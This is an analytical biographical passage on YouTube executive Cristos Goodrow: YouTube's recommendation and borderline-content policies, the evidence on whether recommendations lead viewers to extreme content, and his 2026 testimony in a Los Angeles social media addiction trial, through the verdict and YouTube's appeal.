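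With long videos, people clicked on the new model's suggestions 1.42 times as often as on those of the best existing model, but each view lasted only 0.72 times as long, which works out to roughly the same watch time per suggestion. People also watched a larger fraction of each video, which suggests that the model was choosing shorter ones. Adding the new model's suggestions to YouTube's existing candidates raised satisfaction by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, compared with adding the same number from the old model. YouTube's ranking model also uses Semantic IDs, and *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the technique, uses that model as one of its two main examples.

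## His public answers to charges of extremism and addiction

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow explained why YouTube can't rely on survey ratings alone. A viewer can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and software trained only on such ratings would offer that viewer more of the same. Some critics said the recommendations led people from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Others said YouTube had set out to get people addicted, and Goodrow answered that charge under oath in Los Angeles in February 2026.

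### How YouTube rates videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content, its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-earth videos and false claims about 9/11. It left the videos on the site and said the change would apply to less than 1% of the content on YouTube. Goodrow later explained that misinformation is harder to ban than terrorist content because it changes quickly and people often disagree about what qualifies.

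Human raters in many countries make the first judgments, using published guidelines. To decide how authoritative a video is, they ask whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise it needs to do so, and what reputation the speaker and channel have. They also note its topic and whether it is satire. To decide whether it is borderline, they ask whether it is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Doctors and other certified experts help with specialist subjects. According to the polling company YouGov, each evaluated video gets about nine opinions.

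Raters can watch only a tiny part of what is on YouTube, so engineers train classifiers on the raters' scores and use the classifiers to score everything else. On news and information topics, the higher a video's authoritativeness score, the more the system promotes it. The system demotes any video classified as borderline, even if clicks, watch time and survey ratings all favour it. Goodrow wrote that after a video about the COVID-19 vaccine he would see reputable sources in Up Next and no misleading vaccine videos, "to the extent that our system can detect them".

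That condition matters because rare things are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 videos in 10,000 are borderline, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will demote 90 borderline videos and 198 acceptable ones. With a stricter threshold, it would demote fewer acceptable videos but miss more borderline ones. Goodrow gave no error rates for the real classifiers.

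### The figures he gave in 2021

Goodrow cited a 70% fall in US watch time on borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. This measure is reasonable if the worry is that YouTube introduces people to such videos, but it leaves out viewing that starts from a search, a subscription or a link on another site. A subscriber to a conspiracy channel could keep watching it without affecting the figure. YouTube also decided what counted as borderline. If it used the same classifiers to demote videos and to measure the result, which seems likely, the figure also left out any borderline videos the classifiers failed to detect.

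He also wrote that consumption of borderline content from recommendations was "significantly below 1%". He didn't say 1% of what, but he probably meant all viewing, because YouTube's stated goal was to get these views below 0.5% of total views. People watch a billion hours of YouTube a day, so 0.5% of watch time would be five million hours. The low share is also weak evidence that demotion worked, since the change applied to less than 1% of the content on YouTube.

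Goodrow's third figure was for tabloid-style videos. He wrote that demoting them had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. His essay omits the initial 0.5% loss that he had described in Doerr's book. The two accounts are compatible, but anyone who had judged the policy after its first three weeks would have concluded that it reduced watch time.

Goodrow offered the tabloid result as evidence that borderline content does not get the most engagement. It is only indirect evidence, because people might tire of shocking thumbnails and still find a conspiracy theory engaging. He added that flat-earth videos outnumber round-earth ones but get far fewer views on average. But by then YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for more than two years, which would have reduced their views whatever people thought of them.

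His surveys showed that borderline content satisfied only a very small portion of viewers. This answers the claim that most people want it, but doesn't show what a personalised system would do if nobody intervened, because such a system is built to show a video to the few people who will like it, even if it is unpopular with everyone else.

His argument about money was better supported. YouTube's rules bar ads from much borderline content, and many advertisers avoid the rest, so the company earns little directly from the time people spend watching it.

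### Studies of extreme recommendations

Goodrow also wrote that recent outside research had found that recommendations "aren't actually steering viewers towards extreme content", and that people's political viewing on YouTube reflected preferences they showed elsewhere online.

Some of the research available in 2021 supported him. As *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) recounts, Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that the system tended to favour mainstream media over fringe channels. In 2021, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found from browsing records that most viewers of extreme videos went to them directly or followed links from other sites. But the same review describes a large 2020 audit that found recommendations could lead users along paths to extremist content. Goodrow did not mention any such results.

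A much larger audit also provides evidence against his position. Its researchers used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate viewers of different political leanings, and recorded what YouTube recommended to them. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), they found an increase in recommendations from channels linked to extremist or conspiratorial content, particularly for accounts that imitated viewers on the extreme right.

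Neither method quite tests Goodrow's claim. Browsing records show what people watched but not what they would have watched without recommendations. An audit shows what YouTube offers, but an account with a history of extreme videos will probably get more of them from any system that tries to match viewers' tastes.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compares the viewing of real users with that of bots that follow the recommendations. The recommender is to blame for extreme viewing only if the bots watch more extreme videos than the users do. The study found that since YouTube's 2019 changes, viewing has mostly reflected people's own preferences, and that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role".

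This result is compatible with the sock-puppet result. For example, a committed far-right viewer might watch 20 extreme videos out of every 100. A bot with the same history that follows the recommendations might get 12, and a bot with a neutral history might get one. Comparing the two bots in an audit would show that YouTube serves extreme videos far more often to the far right, while comparing the first bot with the person in a study would show that YouTube moderates the person's viewing.

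The better evidence therefore favours Goodrow on whether recommendations make the typical viewer more extreme, at least since 2019. It doesn't rule out that effect in the earlier system, which he was running while YouTube pursued the billion hours. Recommendations may also make a small group's viewing worse without changing the average much. And Goodrow used "steering" in a narrow sense, which leaves out recommendations that keep supplying extreme videos to someone who already likes them.

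### His testimony in Los Angeles

The addiction case concerned a 20-year-old Californian, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. She sued YouTube, Instagram's owner Meta, TikTok and Snapchat, but the last two settled before the trial. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Goodrow on 23 February 2026.

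Lanier argued that YouTube wanted more of people's time, built features to get it, had evidence that too much watching did harm, and employed executives who profited from it. The table compares his claims with Goodrow's replies, as the Nigerian broadcaster Channels Television (2026) and Dinzeo reported them.

| Lanier's premise | Goodrow's reply |
| --- | --- |
| YouTube set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours a day | The goal measured value to users, not addiction |
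| Recommendations and autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, put users on a "treadmill of continuous checking" | "We don't want anybody to be addicted to anything", and a lot of scrolling would mean that the recommendations were failing |
| Internal documents cited outside research on the harm of watching too much | Children should not lose sleep over YouTube, which is why it has timers and reminders to take a break |
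| Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, so he profited from more watching | "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" but to give people "the most value" |

Goodrow also objected to Lanier's comparison of YouTube with Facebook and Snapchat, saying that people don't go to YouTube to connect with friends or send vanishing messages. He told the court that he had let his own children watch for five or six hours a day and considered this "very good" for them, according to *YouTube VP Says 5-6 Hours Daily 'Very Good' For His Kids* (Clough, 2026).

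The statement that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" is hard to reconcile with the years from 2012 to 2016. Goodrow had proposed the switch to watch time under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time", and his engineers then looked for gains as small as 0.2%. He defended the goal by saying that hours measured value, but if YouTube believed that, it had every reason to increase the hours. The statement describes the present system more plausibly, since that system also predicts how viewers will rate a video, and even before 2016 YouTube had accepted a temporary loss of watch time from the tabloid policy. But the earlier years mattered in this case because K.G.M. was about six when YouTube chose the goal and ten or eleven when it reached it.

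Goodrow told jurors that people should find what they want as quickly as possible and that scrolling frustrates them. The next day, Dinzeo reported, he said the recommendation engine was designed to limit endless scrolling. His answer is true, but it covers only the time people spend choosing a video, and Lanier was concerned with all the time they spend on YouTube. Software that immediately finds another appealing video reduces the time spent choosing but may well increase the total, and autoplay removes the choice altogether.

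### The internal documents

Rachel Lanier's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a Senate subcommittee describes more of the trial exhibits. She worked on the case with her father, Mark Lanier, so her selection is one-sided, and she does not record which exhibits he showed Goodrow. A slide from March 2013 gives watch time as 175 million hours a day and the target as a billion by 2016. Another lists autoplay among the features meant to increase daily users and watch time per visit. This evidence ties autoplay to the billion-hour goal more firmly than anything in Goodrow's own accounts.

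Some of the exhibits that mention addiction are stronger evidence than others. In an email chain from June 2012, someone described the goal as "not viewership, it's viewer addiction". According to Creator Handbook, a site for online creators, a YouTube executive accepted that the messages were real but said they concerned a separate app for making videos. The subject line, "Notes from iOS Creator App Review", supports the executive's account. A presentation from February 2016 is harder to dismiss, because in it the team responsible for the main app wrote that they aspired to make the app "Addictive". People in the technology business use the word loosely to mean very appealing, but the team also wrote that the app should "compel" users to return more and more often.

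In a 2015 presentation, Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, compared technology products to slot machines, which are hard to leave because the rewards come unpredictably. Harris was warning colleagues, so the slides are evidence of what people at Google had heard about the risk, not of what YouTube intended.

The exhibit closest to Goodrow's work is a 2019 strategy paper. *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026) attributes it to Search and Discovery and two other teams. The report's publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, campaigns against large technology companies, but it quotes the paper directly. According to the paper, getting people to use YouTube more often each day was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve their digital wellbeing. A few months later, in the January 2020 podcast interview, Goodrow named viewers returning on another day as his first sign of success. That isn't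 the same as opening the app ten times in one day, and there is no evidence that he wrote the paper or that Lanier questioned him about it. Still, people in the part of YouTube he led had recognised that more frequent use could conflict with users' wellbeing.

The argument from pay is weaker. Many executives own shares in their employers, and one teenager's viewing has no noticeable effect on Alphabet's share price. Goodrow's pay gives jurors a reason to treat his testimony with caution, but it is little evidence of how YouTube works. Fortune (2019) reported a closer connection between pay and viewing. YouTube used measures such as watch time to guide how it paid staff and built its software, though Fortune did not report how this affected Goodrow's own pay.

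### The verdict and the appeal

YouTube's lawyers also disputed that K.G.M. was addicted. Luis Li said in his opening statement that she had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over the previous five years, as Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026) reported. He also told jurors that about 10,000 pages of medical records contained no example of an addiction to YouTube (Fortune, 2026). These are serious points, but the five-year average leaves out her childhood because it starts when she was about fifteen.

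On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies. It answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. It found that YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, knew or should have known of the danger to minors, and failed to give adequate warning. It also found that both the negligence and the failure to warn were substantial factors in harming K.G.M. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, Good Morning America (2026) reported.

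The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and found YouTube 30% responsible, making its share $900,000. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, including another $900,000 against YouTube, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). Meta's total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The companies had relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Kuhl replied that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices and that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding substantial evidence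 that YouTube used features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". Goodrow had told the jury nearly the opposite. But Kuhl was deciding whether the jury had enough evidence for its verdict, not whether she agreed with it.

YouTube filed a notice of appeal on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No decision on the appeal was known by early December 2026.

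Goodrow was a witness, not a defendant, and none of the form's seven questions mentions him or any other individual. The jury did not have to decide whether he was telling the truth about his intentions, because a company can be negligent even if its engineers sincerely want to give people something valuable. The punitive damages are harder to reconcile with his testimony, because they rested on a finding, by clear and convincing evidence, that YouTube had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", though that finding is also about the company. The questions cover "design or operation" as a whole, so the answers don't show how much the jurors blamed the recommendations Goodrow's teams built and how much they blamed autoplay or other features.
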